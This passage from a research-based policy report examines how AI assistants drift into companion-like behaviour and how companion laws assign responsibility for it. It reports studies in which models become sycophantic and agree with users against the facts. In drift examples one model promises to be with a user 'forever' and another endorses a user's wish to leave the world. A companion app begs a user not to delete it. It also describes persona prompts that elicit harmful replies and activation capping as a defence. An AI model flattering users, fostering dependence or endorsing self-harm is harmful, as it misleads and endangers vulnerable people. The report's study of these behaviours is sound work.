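Instructing a model to be warm has a weaker effect than training it to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues put warmth instructions in the system prompts of three models and found smaller, less consistent losses of accuracy. The largest losses occurred when users stated false beliefs, at 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. Shi and colleagues compared eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B and found that the results depended on the model and the task. A generally warm prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's score on factual recall from 73% to 62% but raised Llama's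 mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt encouraged the model to work through the problems. The finding relevant to companionship is that warm prompts reliably made both models more empathetic.

The persona in a prompt can also change a model's behavior. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 models a range of personas and measured how often each model agreed with users against the facts. In nine models, more agreeable personas led to more sycophancy, with a correlation as high as 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B. The other four showed no such effect. Among them, the very small Qwen 3 0.6B was sycophantic every time, whatever its persona, and GPT-OSS 20B showed a moderate negative correlation. Operators therefore can't predict from one model how a friendly persona will affect another.

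Even without a persona, the topic a user raises affects how human an assistant seems. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) compared five prompting strategies and found that technical questions mostly drew replies that set boundaries, while emotional ones drew rich expressions of empathy.

In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions on top of general-purpose models. Nine described their companions as romantic partners, and six had never programmed before. They had added memory files, other software tools or timers that start the model so it can message them first.

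Feng and colleagues also inspected the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four work assistants. Both kinds used the same mechanisms for memory, timers and unprompted messages. A work assistant typically uses them to keep a task going, whereas a companion may use a timer to write a diary entry about its own day or contact a user who has been silent. A list of a product's features would therefore not show whether it is a companion or a work assistant. The difference lies in the prompts and settings, which in these cases the user may have written, and this makes it harder to decide who is responsible.

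Memory of past conversations can change a model's behavior even without a persona prompt. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave models, with or without a student's chat history, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. A judge model checked whether each reply found any fault with the post's writer.

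A short profile of the student, like those that memory features store, made uncritical replies 45% more frequent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout didn't change significantly with a profile but became 25% more agreeable when it received the conversations themselves. GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly with either. Llama 4 Scout also became 15% more agreeable after invented conversations unrelated to the student, so some of the effect comes from long context alone.

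*Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports a similar result from tests of five models and three memory systems, using artificial conversations in which a user repeats a misconception. Models with a memory system agreed with the misconception more often than models given the old conversations directly. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts to store. One plausible reason is that a note such as "the user believes X" records the belief without the assistant's correction.

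These memory experiments measured agreement, and more agreement doesn't amount to a relationship. But they show that an operator can change its assistant's manner by turning on a feature meant to save users from repeating themselves.

### The Assistant Axis

Drift can also happen within one conversation, with no system prompt and no stored memory. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this drift in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations. They subtracted the average activation across the characters from the average for the model's normal replies. The resulting direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, measures how close the model is to its usual assistant character.

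Next they simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long, with one of three other AI models playing the user. The models stayed near their assistant character during coding and writing help. They moved far away from it when the user worked through emotional problems as if in therapy, and when the user pressed the model about its own nature and awareness. This happened for all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

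The content of the latest message mattered most, explaining between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. In one example, a user made Qwen play an insider-trading broker, and ordinary requests for explanations later brought it back to its assistant character. Length alone is a poor sign of drift. A hundred turns about a database may cause less drift than five about a bereavement, so a law that identified AI companions by the number of turns would also cover many systems used for programming.

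In one example of drift, a user told Qwen about a trauma they had kept secret and gradually withdrew from other people. The model presented itself as someone who would always listen, and later wrote "I will be with you forever". In another, a user grew attached to Llama, which eventually claimed a special bond and then endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Nobody had asked either model to be a companion, but a reader could easily find in the transcripts the "affection or attachment directed toward the user" that the revised GUARD Act describes. People or AI models played these users, and the researchers chose the scripts because they might lead to worrying replies, so the examples show that such drift is possible but not how common it is.

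Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the movement. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum value τ for a model's position on the axis and corrects the activations h whenever they fall below it:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the minimum is 5 and a reply's activations are at 2, the formula adds 3 units of v to bring them to 5. If they are at 7, it changes nothing. The researchers set the minimum near the model's normal average and applied it in several layers at once.

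Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama when prompts told the model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts had succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut still leaves harmful replies in about a quarter to a third of cases. Capping did not lower scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. For the emotional conversations, the researchers only replayed individual examples, in which the capped models still offered comfort but also suggested contact with other people.

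A developer could use the same measurement as a warning signal in a deployed assistant. It would first have to repeat the study on its own models, because the three in the study were well behind the frontier and didn't use step-by-step reasoning.

### Coding sessions and fading characters

A model can drift from its assistant role during coding work. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real working sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. They copied the context at various points, added an unrelated personal question to the copy and compared the answer with one given after meaningless text of the same length. When asked about its favorite programming language, a model that might deny having preferences after the meaningless text chose Python after hours of debugging.

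Ding and colleagues found that in one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of the 23 models they tested lost at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The change had often appeared by the first measurement and didn't grow steadily after that. Their results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues because they asked personal questions after very long sessions, while Lu and colleagues measured activations during short conversations about code. A coding assistant may behave normally while it gets coding questions but answer more personally once the subject changes.

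Choosing Python is very different from professing love, though New York's Article 48 would bar a model from doing it with minors because it counts as a personal opinion. The drift was also easy to reverse. One short exchange reminding the model of its role restored the usual style in nearly all the models tested. Other short exchanges seemed to help too, so the interruption may matter more than the reminder.

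Models can also stop playing a companion character over a long conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several experiments in which models gradually stopped following the role in their instructions and returned to their default style, in one case within eight rounds. A common explanation is that the system prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text the model attends to. The virtual partner in a companion app may therefore sound more like an ordinary assistant after an hour. But an operator's instruction not to act as a romantic partner could also lose its effect, because it is in the same system prompt.

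### What relationship-seeking models do to users

Such shifts matter to legislators mainly if they affect people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that tested this. The researchers trained a steering vector for relationship-seeking. They defined this trait by human-like signals, such as humor and simulated emotion, and by actions that build a bond, such as sharing supposed details about oneself. By adding or subtracting the vector, they made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, from the most distant (a dose of −1) to the most relationship-seeking (+1), with the unmodified model at 0.

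Researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version of an AI system. The participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal and emotional matters or politics. Only some versions could draw on earlier conversations.

People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but after 20 sessions the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations, a sign of attachment, was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions than with distant ones, and this gap widened over the month. Participants also moved 14 points further towards seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool. The relationship-seeking versions did not improve their emotional and social health.

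The researchers classified 23% of all participants as showing signs of dependence, meaning that they liked the AI less over time but felt sadder when conversations ended. They estimated that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one for every 11. The classification is based on questionnaire answers over four weeks and is not a diagnosis.

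A dose of about 0.5 produced the most attachment, and the strongest dose put some people off. A law aimed only at chatbots that declare their love could therefore miss the moderately friendly ones that people grow most attached to. Memory of earlier conversations had little effect on attachment, although several legal definitions depend on it. Participants tended to feel that relationship-seeking versions remembered them even without memory, which may be why actual memory added so little.

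### Drift in assistants that people use

Nearly all of these experiments changed a model on purpose or simulated its users. Evidence from deployed assistants is more limited, but some of it suggests they have moved in the same direction. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on 100 test prompts and found that relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.3 in their trial, not far below the dose that produced the most attachment.

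At least one clear case of unwanted drift has also occurred in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's personality that it had meant as an improvement, because the update had made the assistant too sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this case as a sign that their results apply outside the laboratory.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) comes closest to measuring behavior in real use. In its collection of ChatGPT conversations, 47.1% of the assistant's messages contained some human-like behavior, and the share grew over time without a matching change in how users wrote. How many of these messages a law would cover depends on which behavior it names. About 31% of all messages contained claims to personhood, such as the word "I", which the first version of New York's Article 48 would have barred. About 17% expressed an inner state, as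 in "I am glad", which a strict reader could count as suggesting human emotions under the version that became law. Only about 4% built a relationship with the user, and that category includes simple sympathy for someone in trouble.

These figures don't measure how often an assistant's behavior would bring it under one of these laws. New York's Article 47 covers only systems that do three things together, and most of the other companion laws refer to a lasting relationship, while the study classified single messages. A better estimate would need conversations linked by user and labeled against the wording of each law, and someone would have to repeat it after every major update. The results also depend on which models were tested. Many of the experiments used systems from 2024 and 2025, and the results for GPT 5.1 and the newest open models suggest that some kinds of drift may be getting weaker,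 even as assistants become friendlier by default.

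## When a change in behavior changes legal status, and who is responsible

Suppose a company offers the public a general-purpose assistant that runs on another firm's language model. The assistant remembers earlier conversations, but it has a neutral tone and never asks about feelings, and the company promotes it for everyday questions. It could become more like a companion in several ways. The company could fine-tune the model to sound warmer. It could write a system prompt that turns the assistant into Mia, a cheerful friend who asks every evening how the user feels. Or a user could write a companion character for their own use on the settings page, without the company changing anything.

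The resulting conversations might be almost identical, but the legal consequences differ. Some laws apply when the company makes a decision, such as giving the assistant a new purpose or feature. Others apply when the assistant behaves in a certain way, regardless of who caused it.

### A new purpose under the EU's Article 25

The EU AI Act places most of its duties for high-risk systems on the provider, normally the company that put the system on the market. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways another company can take over that role: putting its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The third applies to any AI system, "including a general-purpose AI system".

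A prompt alone can change a system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose system and writes a prompt template that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without altering any parameters. Mia does not have this effect, because companionship is not one of the act's high-risk purposes. For the same reason, neither the warmer tone nor the user's character changes the assistant's status under Article 25.

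The rule is harder to apply when nobody decides to change the purpose. In another of Schnurr's examples, an employer gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant, and some people in the personnel department use it to compare candidates. If that use counted as changing the assistant's purpose, many employers would become providers of high-risk systems. An AI agent might also take up a high-risk task on its own while pursuing a broader goal, and it is not obvious under Article 25 who would have changed the agent's purpose.

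A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Schnurr points out that a general-purpose assistant has never had such an assessment, so there is no baseline to compare a change with.

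The amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keep all three triggers but change the companies' obligations to each other. The original provider must now give the new one adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to late 2027 or 2028 according to Schnurr.

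### The one-third rule for modified models

Article 25 concerns systems. For general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The law firm Freshfields explains that this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

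According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the new provider's duties cover only its modification, and the rule doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training always counts as part of the same model. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The rule was still current in June 2026, when Schnurr cited it, and the July amendments to Article 25 don't affect it.

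The arithmetic shows why a companion company will almost never meet this test. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, and fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters. They cancel out:

compute of the modification / original compute ≈ new tokens / original tokens

For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would therefore need to use more than 5 trillion tokens, which is 500,000 times the 10 million used by the fine-tuning run in the earlier example. If the company didn't know the original model's training compute, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, still about 8,000 times what that run used. The Mia prompt uses no training compute.

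The rule can also apply when the relevant behavior hasn't changed. A company that trains the model on another 6 trillion tokens of legal and medical text becomes a provider, even if the model treats a lonely user exactly as it did before. That makes sense for a rule meant to identify new capabilities and risks, but a legislature can't use the same test to decide when an assistant has become a companion.

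### The three changes under the companion laws

The table shows what each change does to the assistant's status. It assumes that minors can use the assistant and that no exemption applies.

| Law | Warmer fine-tuning | The Mia prompt | A user's own character |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | No change | No change | No change |
| New York, Article 47 | Probably no change | Becomes an AI companion | Unclear |
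| New York, Article 48 | Already covered, but may add flattery | Already covered, but adds prohibited features | Already covered, but may add prohibited features |
| California, SB 243 and SB 1119 | Probably covered already | Probably covered already | Probably covered already |
| GUARD Act, as reported | May become an AI companion | Probably becomes one | May become one |
| China's measures | May come into scope | Probably comes into scope | Unclear |

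Mia's evening question is the one act under Article 47 that the assistant lacked, since its memory and personal conversations already counted as the others. The company must then remind users that they are talking to an AI, among other duties. The change would normally take effect when the company releases the prompt. Fine-tuning the model to be warmer has the same result only if the model starts asking such questions itself.

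New York's law is unclear in two ways about the user's character. It covers systems "designed to simulate" a relationship but doesn't specify whether a user's design counts. Its definition also requires the system to ask "unprompted or unsolicited" questions, and a user who wrote "ask me every evening how I feel" has arguably solicited all of them. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reads the law as also covering chatbots that merely act as companions. That reading would help bring the user's character into scope, but it gives little weight to the word "designed".

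The GUARD Act has no such gap. Under the U.S. Senate text, a persistent character can help make a chatbot an AI companion, no matter who wrote the character. One user could therefore put the chatbot's legal status in doubt without the company changing anything or knowing about it. Since the bill requires age checks for AI companions, a cautious company would have to check ages from the start or prevent users from creating such characters.

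In California and in states such as Colorado, the law probably covered the neutral assistant before any of the changes. Under a broad definition, changes in behavior matter less to whether a system is covered, but they can still trigger new duties.

### When an update requires a new assessment

China requires a safety assessment when a provider launches a human-like service, adds human-like features to an existing service, or uses new technology that significantly changes a covered service, according to Latham & Watkins. Growth past a set number of users also triggers an assessment. The provider sends the assessment to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews it in writing.

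The duty to assess added features fits Mia well, because the company knows what it is adding and can postpone the release. The assessment must cover users' ages and how long they use the service, and an existing service already has records of both. It is less clear whether fine-tuning a model to be warmer adds a "feature". When a user writes a character, the company isn't adding a feature. It added one when it introduced the settings page for characters, so that would be the sensible time to assess the risk. If the user types the character into an ordinary conversation instead, there is no release to assess.

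Under California's SB 1119, the test is instead whether a companion chatbot has undergone a "substantial modification". The text in GovBuddy defines this as a new version, release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". From July 2027, an operator that allows child users must assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. It must also document how it evaluated each kind of harm to children and take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it finds.

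This definition covers more kinds of change than China's rule on added features, because it also counts an edit to a system prompt as an update. Mia clearly gives the assistant a new function. Fine-tuning the assistant to be warmer may also count, because the loss of accuracy that Ibrahim and colleagues found is a measurable change in performance, although the law doesn't specify how large a change is "material". A character created by a user doesn't require a new assessment, nor does drift from long conversations or accumulated memories, because these aren't updates by the operator.

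The operator's own risk assessment also determines whether it needs another independent audit. After its initial audit, an operator must be audited again before releasing a substantial modification if the assessment shows an increased risk to children, so it has a financial reason to conclude that the risk hasn't increased. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032, so until then the operator of a small companion app could release a riskier version after only its own assessment.

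Gradual change is a problem for both the EU and California. Suppose a company considers a change of one point on a ten-point scale of warmth to be material, and each monthly update adds 0.2 points. No single update is material, but the assistant is 2.4 points warmer after a year. If the company compared each version with the last one it assessed, instead of the previous month's, the fifth update would trigger a new assessment. For the EU, Schnurr similarly suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would raise compliance costs.

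An operator's product can also change when its supplier updates the model. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm. A routine update to the first can make the second less reliable, even though the second has not itself changed. Similarly, a supplier could replace the model behind Mia overnight. To comply with SB 1119, the operator would need a contract that lets it keep the old version until it has assessed the new one.

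### Who counts as the operator

The laws mostly assign these duties to whoever offers the chatbot to the public, but they word the test differently. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to a person who makes a companion chatbot "platform" available to a user, while SB 1119 omits the word "platform" and refers only to the chatbot. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) includes affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners in Article 47's definition of the responsible party.

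| Law | Central wording | Supplier that only sells access to a model | User who publishes a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | "makes a companion chatbot platform available" | Probably not | Probably not |
| SB 1119 | "makes a companion chatbot available" | Probably not | Unclear |
| Article 47 | "operates for or provides an AI companion" | Arguable | Unclear |
| Article 48 | "provides a covered AI companion" | Probably not | Unclear |
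| GUARD Act, as reported | "makes publicly available to end consumers" | No, if it sells only to businesses | Unclear |

A model supplier has a good argument that it isn't an operator. Both New York laws define an AI model as a component of an information system and a companion as a whole system, so a company that supplies only the model doesn't provide the companion. Article 47's clumsy phrase "operates for" could arguably cover a supplier that runs the model on its own servers for the app, but Article 48 drops that phrase. A supplier that also owns the app, or offers its own assistant to the public, would still be an operator of that product.

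The GUARD Act has become more favorable to suppliers. Its original version applied to anyone who "owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" a chatbot to people in the United States. The reported version covers only those who offer one to consumers.

People who write a character only for themselves aren't operators in any ordinary sense. But if someone publishes a virtual boyfriend in an app and thousands of strangers talk to him, the author literally makes a companion available to users. SB 243 doesn't treat the author as an operator, because the author doesn't offer a platform. SB 1119 is less clear, though Eichen and Leong treat its definition of an operator as the same as SB 243's. A court would probably hold the app responsible, because the author can't check ages, turn off memory or arrange an audit. Responsibility is harder to assign when a business publishes its own companion on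 another company's platform, since both could be operators.

Sometimes there may be no operator. If one of the women Feng and colleagues interviewed runs her companion's software on her own computer and buys only access to the model, nobody is offering her the companion. That gap seems acceptable for an adult who built the companion deliberately, but it also leaves a technically skilled 15-year-old unprotected.

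New York limits operators' ability to pass the responsibility to others. Under the New York State Senate text of Article 48, a contract can't shift liability to a person in exchange for access to the service, so an operator can't use its terms of service to make users pay for violations by the characters they write. A court must also hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they structured themselves to purposely and unreasonably avoid liability and that structure would frustrate recovery.

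The EU's July 2026 amendments divide responsibility in another way. They include a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can violate the ban without intending that use, if the result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The organization using the system violates the ban only if it uses the system for that purpose.

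A law on AI companions could adapt this test. The company would be responsible for a romantic character that any user can obtain by typing a request, unless the company had reasonable safeguards against such requests. It wouldn't be responsible for a character that a customer created by retraining the model. This seems fairer than a test based only on who typed the prompt, because the company decides how easily a prompt can change its assistant.

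### AlienChat and responsibility for a prompt

The same reasoning would make the company responsible for Mia, because it wrote the prompt that produced the behavior. It would probably apply to the warmer model too. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but the company chose the training examples and could foresee their effect. For a character created by a user, more would depend on the app's design and safety settings, including whether the company encouraged or tried to prevent such characters.

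The AlienChat case is limited evidence about companion laws. The court applied a criminal law on obscene material, so it had to decide who produced certain content, not whether the app belonged to a regulated category. China's measures on emotional interaction did not yet exist.

### Model, product, configuration or conversation

Companies have an interest in whether a law treats the parts of their products separately. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system from up to three billion images, argued that its algorithm was separate from its database and therefore neutral. It continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to privacy law. A chatbot company could still make a similar argument, that its model is neutral and the companion is only a prompt.

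Attaching companion status to the model would defeat that argument, but it would cover too many products. One model can run thousands of products, and a single virtual-girlfriend app would make a tax helper on the same model legally a companion. The model is a better unit for regulating dangerous capabilities, which remain in its parameters wherever someone uses it.

The product is easier to regulate because it has a name, an operator and a release date. Age checks and audits need a unit like this. But people who use the same product may be talking to very different systems. One user may have Mia switched on while another has the plain assistant. As Schnurr notes, companies also test updates by sending randomly chosen users to a new version, so two people with the same settings can get different behavior at the same time.

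A configuration is more precise. It is a combination of model version, system prompt, memory settings and safeguards, and the operator can test it before release. A product with two model versions, three built-in personalities and optional memory has 12 configurations (2 × 3 × 2). An operator can manage that many, and SB 1119 reduces the work further by allowing one assessment for a set of comparable chatbots. If users can write their own characters, the number of configurations is unlimited, so the operator would have to test a varied sample of characters and the safeguards that apply to all of them.

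A single conversation is the unit closest to the harm, but it is a poor basis for deciding a whole product's legal status. One user's romantic conversation with an assistant that everyone else uses for recipes shouldn't trigger an audit of the product. It can still justify showing that user a break reminder or a crisis message, even if the user wrote the character the assistant is playing.

The law could attach different duties to different units. It could require age checks and audits for the product, new tests when a configuration changes, and reminders based on what happens in a conversation. The operator can carry out all of these duties, but it needs its supplier to tell it when and how the model has changed. The EU's amended Article 25 requires original providers to share such information about systems that become high-risk. SB 1119 requires the operator to assess its chatbot but places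 no matching duty on the company that supplies the model.

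## Testing whether a system shows the regulated behavior

An operator or official has to measure what an assistant does to decide whether an update has turned it into an AI companion. This takes five steps: turn the statutory phrase into labels, choose test users, run the conversations, label the replies, and compare the resulting rate with a set threshold. The second behavior in New York's Article 47, asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", is a good test case because whether an ordinary assistant is covered often depends on it.

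### Turning the phrase into labels

The phrase combines at least three questions that a rater can answer with yes or no:

1. Does the reply ask the user something?
2. Does it ask about the user's feelings?
3. Did the user neither request the question nor raise the feeling?

A reply gets the label only if all three answers are yes. The third question needs a rule about how far back the rater should look. If anything the user has ever revealed counts as a prompt, a chatbot with a long memory could ask about almost any feeling without asking an "unprompted" question. A more sensible rule is to count a question as prompted only if the user raised the feeling in the current conversation. The table applies that rule to invented borderline cases.

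| Exchange | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a train time and the assistant adds, "You must be excited!" | No | This is about a feeling but isn't a question |
| The assistant asks, "Are you happy with this draft?" | No | The question is about the draft |
| The user feels awful about an exam and the assistant asks what upset them most | No | The user raised the feeling |
| The user wants help with a resignation letter and the assistant writes, "Tell me how the job made you feel" | Yes | An instruction can serve as a question |
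| The user mentioned being lonely last week and the assistant asks about it this morning | Yes | The user hasn't raised it today |
| The user wants a packing list for a funeral and the assistant asks how they are holding up | Unclear | The user mentioned a sad event but no feeling |
| The user once told the assistant to ask every evening how they feel | Unclear | The user arguably solicited the question |
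| The user writes that nothing matters anymore and the assistant asks whether they are safe | Separate label | This is a safety check |

Article 48 also covers "content regarding the user's emotions", so the first exchange could still violate it. Each law therefore needs its own labels. Hong Yanqing's "structured empathetic style" would also need labels before anyone could apply it in China.

Raters should be free to answer "unclear". The tester can then report two rates, one that counts the unclear cases as showing the behavior and one that doesn't. If both rates are on the same side of the legal threshold, the unclear cases don't affect whether the system is regulated.

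Raters disagree even about simpler labels. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduced AnthroBench, a test for 14 human-like behaviors. The researchers had 37 professional raters check a sample of 924 exchanges, with three raters for each. The table gives the share of ratings that agreed and Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

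| Behavior | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a personal history | 87% | 0.62 |
| Claiming to have emotions | 71% | 0.31 |
| Validating the user | 70% | 0.27 |
| Showing empathy | 56% | 0.11 |
| Referring to a friendship or romance with the user | 96% | 0.10 |

The last row looks contradictory because the behavior is rare. If raters say yes to 2.5% of messages, two raters who answer at random at that rate will agree about 95% of the time. A regulator should therefore not accept a high agreement rate as proof that a label works.

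The raters agreed most on whether the chatbot claimed a past, which is a factual question, and much less on empathy. This is a reason to break vague statutory terms into factual questions where possible. The term "unprompted" may still be hard to apply, because the rater has to read the earlier conversation. The AnthroBench raters saw only one user message and one reply at a time, and the benchmark deliberately leaves out question-asking.

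### Choosing the test users

The choice of test users can decide the result. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built the *INTIMA* benchmark from 53 Reddit posts in which people described AI companionship. They derived 31 user behaviors from the posts, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and had language models write 368 messages showing these behaviors. Each chatbot answers each message once, and a judge model, Qwen-3, rates how strongly the answer encourages companionship or sets boundaries.

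All four systems tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4) encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. But every test message shows the kind of attachment the benchmark is about, so the results don't show how the systems respond to someone who wants a recipe. The benchmark's closest label to New York's phrase is "retention", which includes follow-up questions that keep a conversation going. But many of the messages already express feelings, so a question about those feelings would be prompted.

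Results also varied with the type of message. When users expressed love or friendship, Claude-4 was the most likely model to resist a human role, but when they disclosed a vulnerability such as grief or loneliness, it was among the least likely to set boundaries. Testing with only one of these message types would have given misleading results for Claude-4.

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) varied how the same simulated users behaved toward a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4 played four adults, including a computer science student and a recently widowed retiree, who each opened with an ordinary request or small talk. They stayed businesslike in some conversations, while in others they increasingly treated the chatbot as human, grew attached to it, came to depend on it, or did all three. The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models and scored each reply from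 0 (sets a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment).

When the users escalated in all three ways, the average score rose by 0.85 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.24 for GPT-5 and only 0.02 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with the businesslike conversations. The choice of character affected the score much less. This suggests that testers should spend more effort varying what users do than varying their age or job, though four characters are too few to be sure. All four were adults, so the study can't show how the models treat children, whom most of the new duties are meant to protect.

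If the law is concerned with average behavior, testers have to weight each group of users by its share of real conversations:

overall rate = sum over groups of (share of conversations × rate in that group)

Suppose an assistant asks unprompted emotional questions in 30% of conversations about users' personal lives and in 0.5% of all others. If 3% of real conversations are personal, the overall rate is 1.4% (0.03 × 0.30 + 0.97 × 0.005). If half the test conversations are personal, the measured rate is 15%, and if all of them are, it is 30%. By choosing different test conversations, a company could accurately report 1.4% and its critics 30%.

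Only the operator knows each group's real share of use, so an outside tester needs the operator's usage data. The tester should also publish the rate for each group, because the average can be low even when the system often asks a small number of lonely users emotional questions.

### Running the conversations

A single reply is a poor basis for the test because a behavior may first appear later in the conversation. AnthroBench tests each system for 14 human-like behaviors in 960 five-turn conversations, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing a user who wants, for example, to plan a trip or cope with burnout. For nine of the behaviors, at least half of the first appearances came after the system's opening reply. After showing one of the behaviors, a system was also more likely to show another in its next reply.

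Earlier messages can change the reply even when the current message is equally personal. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to matched messages from simulated users who had earlier disclosed more or less about themselves. The earlier disclosures made a significant difference in 14.3% of 832 comparisons across four models. How long and how deeply the user had confided seemed to matter more than the single most intimate disclosure.

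The effect also persisted after the conversation changed topic. Kwok and colleagues found 38 differences right after a vulnerable episode. After four turns of everyday talk, 30 remained, and the typical difference was 58% of its original size. In one conversation, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and then moved on to schedules and portfolios. When the user later mentioned looking for a project rubric, the model advised them what to do if the search set off another attack. This wouldn't count as an emotional question because it was advice. If the model had asked whether the user felt panicky again, the label would have depended on how far back in the conversation the raters looked.

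These benchmarks test conversations that the user starts, but a companion app may also send the first message. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested five popular companion apps, including Replika and Nomi, as a new customer would use them. One researcher followed a script on a factory-reset phone, bought a subscription and returned after 4 and 25 hours to record notifications and send another message. Two annotators then independently reviewed recordings of most of the process.

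The two annotators made 575 annotations, of which 171 concerned human-like design. Linky sent many unsolicited messages, and some apps expressed worry when the user had been away. When the researcher announced plans to delete Nomi, it replied, "Wait, please don't go!" The annotators disagreed about only 5 of the 171 human-like features, but the researchers counted disagreements after the two had discussed their notes, so this figure isn't comparable with AnthroBench's. The researchers also didn't measure how often the apps' models behave this way, and their visits were too short to show what happens after months of use.

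A test for Article 47 could combine these methods. On Monday, the simulated user tells the assistant about a family problem. On Tuesday, the user asks for a recipe. The following Monday, the user opens the app and only says hello. The assistant is most likely to ask an unprompted question in the second or third session, or in a notification between those sessions. The tester should use the finished product with its normal memory settings, record the version, and start each run with a new account so that memories don't carry over.

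Testers need separate accounts to test the child version. California's SB 1119 requires persistent memory and notifications to be off by default for children, and limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Eichen and Leong explain that app developers will receive a signal that places each user in one of four age brackets, so a tester would need accounts that send the signal for a child. The tester should also try the settings that parents can change, since some children will have memory switched on.

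| Instrument | Length | Useful for Article 47 | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTIMA | One reply | Labels for retention and human-like replies | Ordinary users, earlier conversation |
| AnthroBench | 5 turns | Rates of relationship-building, human agreement | Question-asking, separate sessions |
| CoMPASS | Up to 12 turns | Score for emotional content the user didn't solicit | A count of questions, realistic user shares |
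| *Beyond Small Talk* | Several turns with a planned history | Effect of earlier disclosures | Separate sessions, a label for unprompted questions |
| App evaluation | Visits over about a day | Notifications, memory features, the real product | A rate, long-term use |

### Asking users about the relationship

Other instruments measure how people experience a chatbot, which might help in applying California's phrase "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Banks (2025), in *Measuring Machine Companionship*, asked 467 people who use AI socially to rate 44 statements about their connection with a named chatbot, such as that the connection "is its own reward". Two groups of statements emerged, one about a meaningful exchange and the other about coordination between the person and the machine. A second sample of 249 people largely confirmed that the scale works as intended.

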